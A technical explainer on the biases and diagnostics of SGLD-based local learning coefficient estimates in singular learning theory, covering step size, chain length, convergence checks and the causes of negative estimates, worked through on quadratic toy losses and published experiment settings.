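where η is noise with variance ε. Each update multiplies the variance of x by (1 − εp/2)² and then adds ε. The variance stops changing at

1 / [p(1 − εp/4)].

Along a direction with precision p, an exact sampler would give a variance of 1/p. The finite step size ε multiplies this variance, and therefore the direction's contribution to λ̂, by 1/(1 − εp/4). The chain diverges once εp exceeds 4, because each update then overshoots w* and lands farther from it than it started.

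Cai checked this on the loss u², whose curvature is 2, at nβ = 10,000. With step sizes that make εp/4 equal to 0.05 and 0.10, the formula gives 0.5263 and 0.5556 instead of 0.5. The averages over five trials were 0.5275 and 0.5549, which differ from the formula's values by much less than the spread between trials.

With ε = 0.001 and γ = 1, the chain is stable only if p is below 4,000 in every direction. This limits the curvature to about 133 at nβ = 30, but only about 0.87 at nβ = 4,621. Keeping the inflation below 5 percent requires a stricter limit, with εp below about 0.19, which lowers the two curvature limits to 6.3 and 0.04. A user therefore can't take the step size from one paper and the temperature from another.

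The values ε = 0.001 and nβ = 30 come from the introductory example in *DevInterp*, the research group Timaeus' page for its devinterp library. These values would make plain SGLD diverge on the image classifier that Chen and Murfet cite, whose largest curvature is about 150. The largest stable step size also tends to shrink as models grow. Lau and colleagues lowered ε from 5 × 10⁻⁷ for deep linear networks with about a thousand parameters to 2 × 10⁻⁸ for those with about 100 million, and they advise tuning separately for each model size.

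At a degenerate minimum, the curvature varies. For the loss u²v², the curvature along u is 2v², so it grows with distance along the arm of the cross, and a step size that is safe near the crossing point becomes unstable far enough out. With Cai's settings, that happens beyond a distance of about 4.5. The chains typically travel a distance of 1, so they rarely get that far. This loss also has no simple correction factor. Cai shows that the equation for the average of u²v² contains the average of u²v⁴, so it can't be solved on its own as it can for the bowl.

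### How long a chain takes to settle

The chain starts at w*, where the variance of x is zero. After k updates the variance has reached a fraction 1 − (1 − εp/2)^(2k) of its final value. For small εp this is close to

1 − exp(−εpk).

The average loss gap in that direction is proportional to the variance, so it follows the same curve. It reaches 63 percent of its limit after 1/(εp) steps and 95 percent after 3/(εp).

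The steepest direction limits ε, and the shallowest direction then determines how long the chain must run. If we want at most 5 percent inflation in the steepest direction and 95 percent settling in the shallowest, the burn-in has to last about

16 × (largest p) / (smallest p)

steps. For the bowl with curvatures 10, 1 and 0.01, at nβ = 30 and γ = 1, that is about 3,600 steps. Raising nβ to 4,621 makes it about 15,000, and so does keeping nβ at 30 and lowering γ to 0.01. Both changes bring the target closer to the true coefficient, and a longer chain is the price. Preconditioned samplers reduce the ratio by rescaling the step for each parameter, which may be why such samplers did best in Hitchcock and Hoogland's tests on deep linear networks.

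Averaging out the sampler's randomness usually takes far fewer steps than removing bias. In a bowl whose directions all lie well above the cutoff, nβ times the loss gap at a single sampled point has mean λ and standard deviation √λ, which is about 3 percent of the mean when λ = 1,000. Long chains are needed mainly to remove bias, so close agreement between several chains of the same length is weak evidence that they were long enough.

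### What published chains had time to measure

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll and colleagues used ε = 0.00005, γ = 0.01, nβ = 30 and chains of 4,000 steps. A direction with curvature 0.1 has p = 3.01, so εpk is 0.60 at the end of the run and the loss gap has reached about 45 percent of its limit. The estimate averages the gap over the last 1,500 steps, which gives 39 percent of the limit. Averaging over all 4,000 steps, with no burn-in, would give 25 percent. Discarding early steps reduces the shortfall but can't remove it, because the chain ends before the gap gets close to its limit.

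In a flat direction only the spring pulls the chain back, and it needs about 1/(εγ) steps to take effect, which is two million here. After 4,000 steps the chain's variance is about εk = 0.2, whereas the local posterior's is 1/γ = 100. The chain therefore stays local because it is short, and it is confined about as tightly as it would be by a spring of strength 1/(εk) = 5, which is 500 times the stated γ. Moderate changes to γ at these settings would hardly affect the estimate, even if the local posterior depends strongly on γ.

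The table applies the same calculation to other published settings. It gives the lowest curvature at which the chain settles to 95 percent by the last step and the highest at which it remains stable. For Lau and colleagues' rows, nβ is n/log n. The *DevInterp* row assumes one step per draw, no burn-in and a weak spring.

| Experiment | nβ | ε | Steps, k | γ | 1/(εk) | Lowest settled curvature | Highest stable curvature |
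|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues, transformers | 30 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 4,000 | 0.01 | 5 | 0.5 | 2,700 |
| *DevInterp*, introductory example | 30 | 10⁻³ | 200 | not given | 5 | 0.5 | 133 |
| Lau and colleagues, ResNet18 | 4,621 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 3,000 | 1 | 1,667 | 1.1 | 4,300 |
| Lau and colleagues, MNIST network | 5,453 | 10⁻⁵ | 400 | 100 | 250 | 0.12 | 73 |
| Lau and colleagues, largest deep linear networks | 72,382 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.04 | 2,800 |

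In every row that gives γ, 1/(εk) is larger than γ, so the length of the run confines the chain in flat directions more tightly than the spring does. But for a small language model, Lau and colleagues used γ = 100 and ε = 0.001 with 200 draws per chain. There 1/(εk) is 5, so the spring takes effect well before the run ends.

The first two rows have the same εk because the introductory example takes a twentieth as many steps, each 20 times as large. Both chains settle in the same directions, but the larger steps lower the highest stable curvature by a factor of 20.

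Comparisons between networks can still be meaningful. Carroll and colleagues call their settings a compromise and keep them the same for all training runs "to allow fair comparison". In the quadratic picture, when the settings are identical, each direction's contribution to the estimate depends only on its curvature, by the same rule for every network. If we rank each network's directions by curvature, and one network is at least as steep as another at every rank, its estimate is at least as high.

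But the bias doesn't cancel when the networks have different mixtures of steep and shallow directions. Suppose one bowl has 100 directions of curvature 1 and another has 150 of curvature 0.1. Their coefficients are 50 and 75, but Carroll and colleagues' settings would give estimates of about 49.5 and 29, which reverses the order.

Short chains may have affected one of Carroll and colleagues' findings. They trained transformers on regression problems drawn from a fixed set of tasks and varied the number of tasks. Networks trained on few tasks memorized them, while those trained on many learned a general method, ridge regression. The estimates for the memorizing networks rose with the number of tasks and eventually exceeded the estimate for ridge regression. But Carroll and colleagues report that the chains at the final checkpoints of the runs with few tasks still looked underconverged. If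 those chains were still rising, longer ones would raise the estimates for few tasks, which could weaken the trend or move the crossing point. The size of the effect depends on how many shallow directions each network has, so measuring it would require running longer chains on those checkpoints.

### Searching for a plateau

Few users know the curvatures of their network, so in practice they tune by trial. Carroll and colleagues ran a grid of ε and nβ values on a small selection of training runs and checkpoints, and plotted λ̂ against ε. They looked for a plateau, a range of ε in which λ̂ hardly changes, visible in the plot as an "elbow". From the settings on the plateau, they chose the largest nβ, to get as close as possible to n/log n, and then the largest ε, to shorten the chain. The chains in the sweep had 500 burn-in steps and 1,000 recorded steps, fewer than in the final estimates.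 They cite a 2024 master's thesis by Xu on tuning the estimator.

The table shows how such a sweep behaves on the three-direction bowl. It gives each direction's expected contribution at nβ = 30 and γ = 0.01, with chains as long as those in the sweep.

| ε | Curvature 10 | Curvature 1 | Curvature 0.01 | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.128 | 0.015 | 0.000 | 0.14 |
| 0.00001 | 0.465 | 0.128 | 0.001 | 0.59 |
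| 0.0001 | 0.504 | 0.465 | 0.015 | 0.98 |
| 0.001 | 0.540 | 0.504 | 0.128 | 1.17 |
| 0.01 | 2.000 | 0.540 | 0.453 | 2.99 |
| Exact sampler | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.484 | 1.48 |

When the step size ε is very small, the chain hardly leaves w*, so the loss gap and the estimate λ̂ are both close to zero. As ε shrinks further, λ̂ becomes proportional to ε. On a plot with a linear vertical axis, these estimates look like a stable plateau at zero. A logarithmic axis for λ̂ shows the slope.

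The estimate comes closest to a plateau between ε = 0.0001 and 0.001, where it rises only from 0.98 to 1.17. It is too low there because most of the shallow direction's contribution is missing. At ε = 0.01 it is too high because the steepest direction alone contributes four times what it should. The curve passes through the correct value between 0.001 and 0.01, but only because the two errors cancel. A much longer chain would separate the two errors. At ε = 0.0001, using 100 times as many burn-in and recorded steps raises the estimate to 1.46.

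A sweep over ε with a fixed number of steps changes both errors at once. Two further runs can distinguish them:

- Double the number of steps, including burn-in, and keep ε the same. If the estimate rises, the chain was too short.
- Double the number of steps and halve ε. The product εk stays the same, so in the bowl nearly all of the change comes from the step-size error.

The second comparison can also be used to correct the estimate. The step-size error is roughly proportional to ε, so doubling the estimate at the smaller step and subtracting the estimate at the larger one removes most of it. For Cai's two measurements, this gives 2 × 0.5275 − 0.5549 = 0.5001. The correction works only if both chains have settled, and it adds noise. Neither comparison rules out directions so shallow that doubling the chain barely changes their contribution to λ̂. For a direction that is only 1 percent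 settled, the increase is less than 0.005.

The devinterp library automates the sweep with a class called EpsilonBetaAnalyzer, which runs the estimator on every combination of the chosen ε and β values (Timaeus, *devinterp package*). By default it uses eight values of each, with ε between 0.000001 and 0.01, and plots the average over the last 50 steps of each chain. It can also show other quantities, such as the acceptance rates that some users monitor. The tool doesn't choose a setting, and its default range of ε excludes the step sizes that Lau and colleagues used for ResNet18 and for deep linear networks. The page for version 1.2 of the library, Timaeus' *DevInterp* (2024), lists as a known issue that LLC estimation is "more of an art than a science".

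Lau and colleagues recommend lengthening the chain until the loss trace stops rising, and warn that even a slow rise can mean the estimate is substantially too low. In their experiments on ResNet18 and deep linear networks, they discarded the first 90 percent of each chain. Like Carroll and colleagues, they calibrated once for each set of ResNet18 experiments and kept the settings fixed so that the estimates were comparable.

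### What a larger batch cannot fix

So far the gradients have been exact. With batch noise, the factor that multiplies a direction's contribution becomes, to first order in ε,

1 + (ε/4) · [p + (nβ)²s²/m],

where m is the batch size and s² is again the variance of the gradient across examples. A larger batch shrinks only the second term in the brackets. The term p comes from moving in finite steps, and it would remain even if every gradient used the whole dataset.

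*Stochastic Gradient Leimkuhler–Matthews Integrator with Second Order Discretization Error* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this split. Let U be the negative logarithm of the target distribution, here the local posterior. For small steps, SGLD's bias is proportional to the step size, and the coefficient is an average involving the Hessian of U plus the covariance of the gradient noise. The covariance goes to zero as the batch grows, but the Hessian term remains. For a bowl, the formula reduces to the factor above.

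Their theorem requires U to curve upward outside some ball and the averaged quantity to change at a bounded rate. A quadratic loss breaks the second condition because it gets steeper without limit. The theorem therefore doesn't directly cover LLC estimation, although the bowl calculation gives the same split for a quadratic loss.

How much a larger batch helps depends on nβ. If the loss is a negative log-likelihood and the network's predictions match the true distribution, s² equals the curvature h. With a weak spring, the batch term is then nβ/m times the step term. At nβ = 30 and m = 1,024, the batch term is only 3 percent as large as the step term, so a larger batch barely helps and the user has to reduce ε instead. At nβ = 4,621 with the same batch size, the batch term is 4.5 times as large as the step term, and a larger batch would help considerably.

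Lau and colleagues compared SGLD with an older full-gradient sampler that corrects the step-size error. On a small ReLU network, with a step size of 0.00001 and SGLD batches of 32, the two gave similar estimates for datasets from 100 to 100,000 examples. This suggests that the step-size error and the error from batch noise were both small in that case. But the test had little batch noise near w*, because the network itself had generated the labels without error, which made every example's gradient zero at w*. The comparison is also weak evidence about chain length, because two samplers taking equally small steps can both fail to settle in the same shallow directions.

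The error bounds also help in choosing the step size for a given number of steps. For an average over N steps of size ε, the bound on SGLD's mean squared error has one term proportional to 1/(Nε), from random fluctuation and the starting point, and another proportional to ε². The bound is smallest when ε is proportional to N^(−1/3). Halving the typical error then takes eight times as many steps, each half as large. The constants are unknown for a real network, so the bound gives a rate of improvement but not a recommended step size.

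Ye and colleagues also study a sampler that avoids the Hessian part. It replaces the fresh noise in each update with the average of two successive noise vectors, so each vector is used in two consecutive steps. It still needs only one gradient per step. In a quadratic bowl with exact gradients, this removes the step-size error at any stable ε. It doesn't change the stability limit or the time to settle, and batch noise must still be controlled. In their experiment with Bayesian logistic regression on MNIST, the estimated mean squared error was smaller than SGLD's at the same step size and batch size.

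### Different meanings of ε

Before copying a step size, the user has to check what it multiplies. In Lau and colleagues' SGLD algorithm, the gradient term has a factor of ε/2 and the noise has variance ε. Cai and Ye and colleagues multiply the gradient by the step size itself and use noise with variance twice the step size, as does Normal Computing's sampling library. The same number therefore means a step twice as large in this second convention. Lau and colleagues switch to it in their appendix, in the formula for acceptance rates.

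*Adaptive Stepsizing for Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) writes SGLD in a third form, with the temperature on the noise instead of the gradient. When this form is applied to L_n, its step size corresponds to εnβ/2. At nβ = 30, a user who enters that value as ε makes the step size 15 times too large.

Other symbols vary too. In Normal Computing's library, the argument called beta is an estimate of gradient noise, and temperature is a separate argument. The update printed in Carroll and colleagues' appendix has γ/2 where their local posterior requires γ, and it lacks the minus sign in front of the gradient. Both are probably misprints, but code that followed the equation literally would increase the loss.

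The *DevInterp* page calls its step size lr but doesn't give the update rule. A user can check which convention an implementation follows by giving it a constant loss and taking one step from w*. The gradient and the pull toward w* are then both zero, so the displacement is only noise. Its variance in each coordinate is ε in Lau and colleagues' convention, 2ε in Cai's, and 2ε/(nβ) if the temperature scales the noise.

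## What can sampling diagnostics reveal, and what do they miss?

Besides the estimate, a run produces the loss at every step and a separate result for each chain, and the user can record acceptance rates and distances from w*. These diagnostics catch some failures reliably, but a chain can pass all the usual checks and still give an estimate far from the true value.

A quadratic loss with 200 directions, half with curvature 100 and half with curvature 0.001, has a true learning coefficient of 100. Carroll and colleagues used nβ = 30, γ = 0.01, ε = 0.00005, and eight chains of 4,000 steps with the first 2,500 discarded. With these settings, a perfect sampler of the local posterior would give 87.5 for this loss. The chains give about 52, even with exact gradients and losses, because 4,000 steps are far too few for the shallow directions to settle.

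### The loss trace

A healthy loss trace rises from the baseline and then levels off. In a bowl-shaped loss basin, with an estimate of λ̂ = 52 and nβ = 30, the trace should level off about λ̂/(nβ) ≈ 1.7 above the baseline. It should typically vary around that level by √λ̂/(nβ) ≈ 0.24, plus batch noise.

Repeated spikes, or losses that become NaN (the marker for an undefined number), usually mean that the step size is too large for the steepest direction. A chain can also diverge without producing NaN. If εp is 4.4, just above the stability limit, each update multiplies the loss gap by 1.44, and the loss overflows single-precision arithmetic only after about 240 steps. A 200-step chain would end before then and return an enormous but finite estimate. A single spike may come from an unusual batch, which the user can check by evaluating the same parameters on other batches.

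If the trace falls below the baseline, the chain has found parameters with lower loss than w*, which can make the estimate negative.

The slow upward slope is the hardest to judge by eye. Carroll and colleagues tried to measure it with the Geweke diagnostic, which divides the difference between the mean of the first 10 percent of the recorded draws and the mean of the last 50 percent by the standard error of that difference. Values between −2 and 2 pass. Most of the chains fell well outside that range, but Carroll and colleagues judged the trends too small to matter and switched to expressing the same difference as a percentage of the overall mean. The difference was below 1 percent at 16 of 25 checkpoints and below 2 percent at 22.

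A large Geweke value suggests that the trace is still drifting, and the percentage gives the size of the drift within the recorded window. We can't infer from either how much further the trace would rise. In the 200-direction bowl, the drift is only 0.15 percent of the estimate, yet the estimate is 40 percent below what a perfect sampler would give. The Geweke diagnostic would miss this shortfall too, because the drift is about a tenth of its standard error. So a drift below 1 percent doesn't justify dismissing a bad Geweke value, though the trend may still be harmless. A much longer run at a few checkpoints would help show whether it is.

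The percentage drift also depends on whether the trace records the raw loss or the gap between the loss and its baseline. If the baseline loss is 2.0 and the gap is 0.1, a 1 percent drift in the raw loss is a 21 percent drift in the estimate. Subtracting the baseline before calculating the percentage is safer.

### Agreement between chains

If different chains give very different estimates, something is wrong or the chains are too short to average out their randomness. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *interpreting complexity* notes that bad settings make estimates differ significantly between chains. Two standard statistics make the comparison more precise.

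The effective sample size (ESS) is the number of independent draws that would estimate the mean as precisely as the chain's correlated draws do. In a quadratic bowl, a direction with curvature h has precision p = nβh + γ, and the loss along it takes about 2/(εp) steps to produce one effective draw. Cullen and colleagues suggest 4 to 8 chains with 200 to 1,000 draws each, and say that ESS matters more than the number of draws. At their standard settings (ε = 0.0001, γ = 5, nβ = 30), a bowl with curvature 3 in every direction needs about 210 steps per effective draw. Four chains of 200 draws, one per step, would then give about four independent draws in total.

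The second statistic, R̂ (pronounced "R-hat"), compares the variation between chains with the variation within them. For chains with N recorded draws each,

R̂ = √[(N − 1)/N + B/(N·W)],

where W is the average variance within a chain and B is N times the variance of the chain means. If the chains are all sampling the same distribution, R̂ is close to 1. *A practical introduction to ODE modelling in Stan for biological systems* (2026), a tutorial on Bayesian modelling, describes its purpose as checking that the chains have converged to one distribution that no longer depends on where they started.

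Common R̂ cutoffs differ greatly in strictness. For chains that have settled, R̂² is roughly 1 plus one over the ESS of a single chain, so an R̂ of 1.1 corresponds to about five effective draws per chain and 1.01 to about fifty. Carroll and colleagues treat values below 1.1 or 1.2 as generally acceptable. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* requires four chains, an R̂ below 1.01, and an ESS of at least 400 by three different measures for its multichain checks. Its version of R̂ cuts each chain in half and compares the halves, so it can also detect drift that all the chains share.

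The 200-direction bowl passes even this standard. Its split R̂ would typically be about 1.008, and its ESS about 930. Individual chains would give estimates within about one point of 52.

The chains agree because they all start at w*. R̂ works best when the chains start far apart, since chains that still depend on their starting points then disagree. Chains that all start at the minimum of the loss miss the same part of the rise in loss, so adding more chains narrows the error bar around the wrong value.

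Starting chains in the example from points drawn from the localization Gaussian would expose the problem. The shallow directions then begin with too much loss instead of too little, and the estimate is about 201. Estimates from the two groups of chains lie on either side of 87.5, and R̂ is far from 1. The saved traces from the checks in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* do begin with a draw from the prior. Scattered starting points are harder to use in a whole network with weak localization. At γ = 0.01, the Gaussian shifts each weight by about 10, which would wreck most networks and could leave the chain near a different minimum.

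Batch noise makes both statistics look better. The noise is nearly independent from one step to the next, so it increases the variance within chains without separating their means. If the share of noise were as large as in Cai's MNIST networks, an R̂ of 1.045 for the full loss would be about 1.01 when computed from the batch losses.

Another option is to compare SGLD with a different sampler. The code repository *lambda_hat*, by danmackinlay, uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) as the reference for networks with up to about 100,000 parameters. HMC uses full-dataset gradients and corrects its step-size error by rejecting some moves. According to the repository's README, HMC is expected to become impractical for larger networks or datasets.

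### The acceptance rate

The Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA) proposes the same kind of move as SGLD, but with the full gradient, and then either accepts the move or stays where it is. SGLD accepts every move, but we can still calculate the probability that MALA would have accepted each one and use the average to detect step-size error.

Let U(w) = nβL_n(w) + (γ/2)‖w − w*‖². For a step from w to w′, the acceptance probability is the smaller of 1 and exp(A), where

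A = U(w) − U(w′) + [‖w′ − w + (ε/2)∇U(w)‖² − ‖w − w′ + (ε/2)∇U(w′)‖²] / (2ε).

The first two terms compare the local posterior at the two points. The bracket compares how likely the sampler is to propose the reverse move with how likely it was to propose the forward one. For very small steps the two parts cancel, and the acceptance probability approaches 1.

In a bowl with many steep directions, the average is close to

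1 − 0.1 · √[Σ (εp_i)³],

so the acceptance rate falls as the step size grows. Lau and colleagues recommend an average between 0.9 and 0.95, and suggest calculating it at only one step in twenty to save compute.

The preprint that Lau and colleagues last revised in September 2024 gives backwards instructions for reaching that range. It reads "Below this range, increase step size to avoid numerical error", and it advises considering a smaller step above the range to save compute. The same wording appears in a companion paper, *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* by Furman and Lau (2024). **The step size should be reduced if acceptance is too low, and can be increased if acceptance is too high.** Both papers correctly explain that low acceptance indicates large numerical errors, so this is almost certainly a slip. But a user who followed the printed advice would keep enlarging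 a step that was already too large until the chain diverged, or keep shrinking one that was already too small until the chain barely moved.

The acceptance formula in both papers also has errors:

- The ratio of densities is upside down. The new point's density belongs in the numerator, as in the documentation of PINTS, a statistics library.
- The papers give log π, the log density, as βnL_n. It should have a minus sign. This cancels the first error in the ratio of densities, but it still reverses the gradient in the proposal term.
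- The proposal uses the second step-size convention, with a noise variance of 2ε. With the step size from their SGLD update, the formula therefore describes a different move from the one the chain made.
- The density leaves out the localization term, although the chain includes it.

Timaeus' code for the devinterp library has the right signs and step convention and includes the localization term. This code is part of the callback-based interface that Timaeus replaced in version 2.

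Batch noise can make the acceptance rate misleadingly low. Suppose nβ is 30 and the batch loss has a standard deviation of 0.02. If the two losses in A come from different batches, noise alone lowers the average acceptance rate to about 0.78, however small the step is. Evaluating both points on the same batch removes most of this effect.

Even an accurate acceptance rate doesn't determine the error, which also depends on the number of steep directions. At an average acceptance rate of 0.93, the contribution to λ̂ can be 27 percent too high with one steep direction, 5 percent too high with 100 equally steep ones, and 0.2 percent too high with a million.

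The acceptance rate depends on the cube of εp, so shallow directions hardly affect it. In the 200-direction bowl, the rate is just under 0.95, which is inside the recommended range.

### Flat traces from frozen or tightly held chains

A very small step size can also flatten the trace by freezing the chain near w*, as Cullen and colleagues warn. In the 200-direction bowl, ε = 10⁻⁹ gives an estimate of about 0.5. Batch noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 would hide most of the remaining rise in the trace and keep R̂ close to 1 and the ESS high. On a fixed batch, the acceptance rate would be almost exactly 1.

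A strong localization term produces a flat trace for a different reason. In the earlier three-direction bowl, setting γ = 100 and nβ = 30 reduces the estimate to a third of the true value, yet with ε = 0.0001 the trace levels off within about 300 steps. The sampler is working correctly, so neither a longer chain nor scattered starting points would reveal the error.

Changing one setting at a time can distinguish a frozen chain from one where localization dominates in every direction. In a frozen chain, doubling the step size ε roughly doubles the estimate, while halving the localization strength γ barely changes it. When localization dominates, halving γ roughly doubles the estimate, while a moderate change in ε has little effect.

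The squared distance from w* is also worth recording. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* reports separate diagnostics for a similar quantity, the mean squared coordinate. With d parameters, there are two useful reference values:

- **dεk** is the expected squared distance after k steps if the chain diffuses freely. A value close to this means that neither the loss nor the localization term has had time to confine the chain.
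- **d/γ** is the expected squared distance if only the localization term confines the chain. A trace that levels off near this value means that the loss has little influence in most directions.

In the 200-direction bowl, the squared distance rises from 12.5 to 20 during the recorded steps, while the loss looks flat. Free diffusion in all directions would give 40 by the end, so about half of the directions are still spreading freely. Tracking this distance catches the failure, but it can also raise a false alarm, because exactly flat directions keep spreading in the same way and contribute nothing to λ̂.

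### Bounds that need no sampler

At a minimum of the loss, λ lies between 0 and d/2, where d is the number of parameters the sampler can change, such as the weights in a single attention head. An estimate above d/2 must be wrong. The step size may be too large, or the temperature may be so high that the chain reaches regions where the loss grows more slowly than a quadratic. A loss that grows in proportion to distance, for example, contributes 1 per direction to the estimate instead of ½.

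For a large network this range is too wide to catch much. The rank r of the Hessian, which is the number of nonzero curvatures, narrows it to

r/2 ≤ λ ≤ r/2 + (d − r)/4.

The lower bound holds because higher-order terms can't flatten a direction that already curves upward. Near w*, the low-loss region is at most about √δ wide in each of the r curved directions, so its volume shrinks at least as fast as δ^(r/2).

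The upper bound comes from a small box around w*, with width √δ in the curved directions and δ^(1/4) in the others. Along the directions without curvature, the loss can't have a cubic term, because it would then drop below the minimum on one side. It therefore grows no faster than the fourth power of distance, which is of order δ inside the box. Terms that mix the two kinds of direction are no larger. The loss gap is thus at most order δ throughout the box, and the box's volume is proportional to δ^(r/2 + (d−r)/4). The low-loss region is at least that large, so λ can't exceed this exponent.

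The loss u²v² has d = 2 and r = 0 at the crossing point, so its coefficient of ½ equals the upper bound. The tiny network y = w₂w₁x has r = 1 at a minimum with nonzero weights, where its coefficient of ½ equals the lower bound.

The bounds depend on which curvatures we count as zero, which is hard to decide in practice. If we treat all 200 in the example as nonzero, both bounds equal 100 and the estimate of 52 is clearly too low. If we treat anything below 0.01 as zero, the bounds become 50 and 75, and 52 looks plausible. The bounds also apply to λ itself, not to a finite-temperature estimate, so an estimate below r/2 may correctly describe the local posterior at the temperature used.

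### Symptoms and first remedies

| Symptom | Likely cause | First remedy | Risk of the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss trace still rising | Chain too short | More steps at the same ε, with a longer burn-in | The chain has more time to escape to lower loss |
| Repeated spikes or NaN | Step size too large | Lower ε | The chain settles more slowly and may stop too early |
| Trace falls below the baseline | w* is not a minimum, or the chain escaped | Check that training converged, then raise γ | Stronger localization hides shallow directions |
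| Chains disagree | Too few effective draws, or one chain escaped | Inspect each trace, then run longer chains | Longer chains may escape too |
| Acceptance below 0.9 | Step size too large, or batch noise | Recalculate on a shared batch; if still low, reduce ε | Slower settling |
| Acceptance above 0.95 and trace still rising | Step size smaller than necessary | Raise ε | More error in the steepest directions |
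| Flat trace at the baseline, estimate near zero | Frozen chain | Raise ε in stages | Instability |
| Flat trace, estimate rises sharply as γ falls | Localization too strong | Lower γ | The chain needs longer to settle and may wander |
| Flat loss trace, distance from w* still growing | Unsettled shallow directions, or exactly flat ones | Run a much longer chain at one checkpoint | Wasted compute if the directions are exactly flat |
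| Estimate above d/2 | Step size or temperature too high | Lower ε, then raise nβ | A higher nβ needs a smaller ε |

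## Why do some estimates come out negative, and what should be done about them?

A low-loss region can't grow when the loss tolerance shrinks, so λ is never negative. But the estimate λ̂ is negative whenever the average sampled loss is below the baseline loss. To explain a negative estimate, we need to know why a chain that started at w* would spend its time at lower loss.

Suppose the chain settles in a region whose lowest loss is L_min, and the volume law holds there with coefficient λ. The average sampled loss is then L_min + λ/(nβ), so

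λ̂ = λ − nβ · (baseline loss − L_min).

The bracket is zero if w* is the lowest point of the region and the baseline is exact. Otherwise the estimate is off by nβ times the bracket's value. If λ = 100, a baseline that is 0.1 too high lowers the estimate to 97 at nβ = 30 and to −362 at nβ = 4,621. A positive estimate can therefore contain a smaller error of the same kind as a negative one.

The baseline can be too high because w* isn't a minimum, the chain has escaped to a different region, or the baseline measurement is noisy.

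### When w* is not a minimum

The simplest example is a loss that slopes and never curves, L(w*) + g·x, where g is the gradient at w* and x is the displacement from w*. The local posterior is proportional to

exp(−nβ g·x − (γ/2)‖x‖²).

This is a Gaussian with variance 1/γ in each direction, centred at −nβg/γ, the point where the spring balances the slope. The average loss gap is g times this displacement, or −nβ‖g‖²/γ. Multiplying by nβ gives

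λ̂ = −(nβ)²‖g‖²/γ.

For a gradient of length 0.1 and γ = 1, the estimate is −9 at nβ = 30 and about −213,500 at nβ = 4,621.

No real loss stays linear over a long enough distance to produce the second number. The chain would have to move a distance of 462 and the loss would have to fall by 46, but a cross-entropy loss can't fall below zero. If a loss is never negative, the estimate can't go below −nβ times the baseline loss.

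Adding curvature makes the example more realistic. If the loss has slope g and curvature h along one direction, and p = nβh + γ as before, that direction contributes

nβh/(2p) − (nβ)²g²(p + γ)/(2p²).

The first term is the usual contribution of up to ½. When the spring is weak, the second is close to nβ · g²/(2h), where g²/(2h) is how much lower the loss is at the bottom of the bowl than at w*. With a slope of 0.1 and a curvature of 1, that difference is only 0.005. At γ = 1, the direction contributes 0.33 at nβ = 30, which looks unremarkable, but −22.6 at nβ = 4,621.

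Such slopes can occur in finished networks as well as in checkpoints from the middle of training. Lau and colleagues trained some ResNet18 networks with a penalty α‖w‖² added to the loss, then sampled without the penalty. At a minimum of the penalised loss, the gradient of the original loss is −2αw, which has length 2α‖w‖. If α = 0.01 and ‖w‖ = 10, the gradient has length 0.2. The chain can lower the loss by moving down this slope, so a stronger penalty can reduce the estimate even if λ stays the same. Adding the penalty to the sampled loss would remove the slope, but it would also add curvature in every direction, which would change the coefficient.

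Sampling on data other than the training set also makes the loss slope at w*, because w* was fitted to different examples. In *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Barajas-Solano (2026) used a fixed set of 256 points for the estimate and fresh points for training. The networks learned to solve the heat equation by reducing the squared error in the equation. Barajas-Solano sampled with the No-U-Turn Sampler, a form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, but estimates early in training were still small and possibly negative, which the paper attributes to checkpoints that were not yet minima. A more accurate sampler can't fix this problem, since it only reaches the lower loss more reliably.

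The same experiments show how changing the scale of the loss can make negative estimates disappear. Barajas-Solano divides the squared error by 2σ², where σ is an assumed noise level. Lowering σ from 1 to 0.01 multiplies the loss by 10,000, which has the same effect as multiplying nβ by 10,000. The smaller σ often gave negative estimates, so Barajas-Solano rejected it and used σ = 1, where the estimate was about 9.5 for every batch size and learning rate. With 256 points and β = 1/log n, an estimate of 9.5 means that the sampled networks had a squared error about 0.41 above the baseline. One of the trained networks had a squared error of 0.0000185, more than 20,000 times smaller, so the positive estimate describes the loss at a scale where the networks solve the equation far less accurately than the trained one.

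### When the chain escapes

An estimate can come out negative even when w* is a local minimum, because the chain can leave it and settle somewhere lower. Barajas-Solano's claim that a negative estimate means w* is not an actual minimum is therefore too strong. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* gives an example in which the localization was too weak to prevent such an escape. It recommends plotting each chain's running estimate, computed from all the steps so far, and uses the plot to spot escapes, as well as chains that diverge or haven't settled.

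The best-documented case is a toy model of superposition, a small network that compresses several features into fewer dimensions and then reconstructs them. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) uses six features and two dimensions, so the weights form six arrows in a plane. Training pauses at arrangements where the longest arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon, and the loss drops each time training moves to another arrangement.

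Chen and colleagues estimated the LLC along 400 training runs, always with ε = 0.001, γ = 1 and 500 full-dataset gradient steps. They couldn't tune the step size for each arrangement because they didn't know in advance which ones a run would visit. The estimates were negative at the most degenerate arrangements, which also have the highest losses. Chen and colleagues explain that the step size was wrong for these points and let the chain drop to an arrangement with lower loss.

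They then made a second set of estimates, with a step size chosen for each group of three arrangements. The step sizes ranged from 5 × 10⁻⁷ at the highest losses to 5 × 10⁻⁵ at the lowest. None of the 18 estimates was negative. Theoretical values are available for three of the arrangements:

| Arrangement | True λ | Estimate, with standard deviation across chains |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 7 | 7.7 ± 0.9 |
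| Pentagon with one positive bias | 8.5 | 9.9 ± 1.3 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 9.0 ± 0.6 |

This is good evidence that tuning helps, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the step size. Chen and colleagues also reduced γ to 0.1, lengthened the chains to 10,000 steps and increased the dataset from 1,000 examples to 5,000. They discarded every chain with more than 5 percent of its samples below the starting loss, which would remove most negative estimates at any step size.

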